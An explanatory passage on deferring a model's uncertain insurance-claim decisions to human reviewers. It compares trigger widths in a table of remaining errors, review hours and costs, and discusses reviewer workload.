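Review time depends heavily on the task. Bondi and colleagues allowed 5–10 seconds for a difficult wildlife photo, so reviewing about 1,000 deferred photos out of 109,000 a month would take at most three hours. An insurance claim might take six minutes.

Suppose an insurer's model handles 10,000 claims and gets 1,000 wrong. The insurer is choosing among three versions of the trigger. The narrowest flags 500 claims, including 300 of the errors. The middle version flags 1,500, including 525 errors, and the widest flags 3,000, including 660 errors. The table shows how many errors remain after review, counting both the errors the trigger missed and those the reviewers make.

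| Claims flagged | Review hours | Reviewers wrong on 5% | Reviewers wrong on 20% | Wrong on 30% of the model's errors and 5% of its correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 725 | 800 | 800 |
| 1,500 | 150 | 550 | 775 | 681 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 490 | 940 | 655 |

If reviewers get 20% of the flagged claims wrong, doubling the review hours from 150 to 300 increases errors, because the model made 135 errors on the additional 1,500 claims and the reviewers would make 300. The last column is probably more realistic, since the cases that are hard for models tend to be hard for people too. In that column, the extra 150 hours remove only 26 errors.

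At $10 per review and $50 per error, the narrowest trigger is the cheapest in all three columns. With reviewers who are wrong on 5% of flagged claims, it costs $41,250, compared with $42,500 for the middle trigger, $54,500 for the widest and $50,000 for no review. At $500 per error, the widest trigger would be the cheapest with those reviewers, but the middle one would be cheaper with reviewers who are wrong 20% of the time.

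If the 10,000 claims arrive every week, the 150 hours of review would take four people working 37.5 hours each. They would have no time left to audit cases where the two answers agree or to handle weeks with more flags than usual. A backlog could push reviewers to work faster and make more mistakes, so the insurer should measure their error rate under a normal workload before widening the trigger.
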